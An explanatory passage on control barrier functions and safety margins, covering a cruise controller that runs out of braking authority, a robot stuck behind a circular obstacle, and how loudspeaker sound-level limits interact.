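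At 32 metres per second, h starts at 42.4 metres. Ignoring air resistance, it falls at 11.6 metres per second even under full braking. The barrier condition lets h fall by at most 0.5·h per second, so if the car is still at that speed when h drops below about 23 metres, even full braking can't satisfy the condition. Yet full braking from the start would have kept h above about 15 metres throughout. The conflict arises because the controller acts only when the condition requires it to, and a smaller α makes this more likely.

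The proposed remedy is the optimal-decay function described earlier, which relaxes the decay rate at a penalty instead of softening the safety limit. An allowed action then exists whenever h is positive. With a penalty weight of 10⁸, the car stayed safe from all four starting speeds, but with a weight of 100, the gap in the run from 32 metres per second fell below the required distance after about 4 seconds. A low penalty lets the car postpone braking until the brakes are too weak. Zeng and colleagues mention an earlier cruise controller whose barrier function already accounts for the braking limit, which avoids the conflict but requires a calculation specific to that machine.

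### Stuck behind an obstacle

A controller can also satisfy its barrier condition forever and never finish its task. In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas simulated a robot that had to reach the point (0, 0) without entering a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4). The controller had to satisfy the barrier condition but could relax its progress requirement in exchange for a penalty. On one path the robot stopped permanently at (0, 6), on the edge of the disc opposite the goal. The disc blocked the direct route, and a small step to either side would have brought the robot no closer to the goal. All the other simulated paths reached the goal.

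Changing p doesn't remove this resting point. A controller that looks no further ahead would also stop there under a plain hard constraint, so the limited lookahead is as much the cause as the barrier. Relaxing the progress requirement can also create resting points in open space. In a version where the robot's own motion carries it away from the goal, it can stop up to √(2/p) units short, or 1.4 units when p is 1.

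Tan and Dimarogonas remove the resting points in open space by starting with a controller that would reach the goal if there were no obstacle and correcting it only as needed. The robot can still get stuck at (0, 6). No smooth controller can reach the goal from every starting point in this layout, and Tan and Dimarogonas leave mode-switching controllers and time-varying barriers to future work. Stopping early may be harmless for a delivery robot, but a spacecraft fails its mission if it stops before reaching its docking position.

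### Useful actions and other limits

A margin on loudness forbids some useful sounds. Suppose staff must make an emergency announcement at 79 dB to be heard over a crowd. A limit of 77 dB would block it, although half a minute at 79 dB would use less than 0.02 per cent of a listener's weekly allowance. NIOSH notes that sound levels can exceed an exposure limit for a while without creating a risk if enough quieter time balances them.

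The designers could therefore apply the margin to the exposure and allow the equivalent of 20 hours at 80 dB instead of 40 hours. Over a full week, this limit gives the same protection as a 3 dB margin, and it leaves room for the announcement. But on its own it would also permit about 7 seconds at 120 dB, and NIOSH warns that a single very intense sound can damage hearing at once. The system would still need a hard cap on the level, high enough to allow announcements.

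Tightening one limit can also reduce the slack under another. Suppose two loudspeakers together must produce 83 dB on a dance floor, which they do at 80 dB each. The first has a limit of 80 dB because it stands near the bar staff, and the second has a limit of 82 dB. If the designers add a 3 dB margin for the staff, the first loudspeaker drops to 77 dB and the second must rise to 81.8 dB to keep the total at 83 dB. The second loudspeaker's slack shrinks from 2 dB to 0.2 dB, so a small error there now puts other people at risk.

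The remedy is to choose the margins together. A 1 dB margin on the first loudspeaker leaves 1.2 dB of slack on the second. If the staff need a 3 dB margin and the second loudspeaker must keep its 2 dB margin, the designers must accept a quieter dance floor, at about 81.8 dB.
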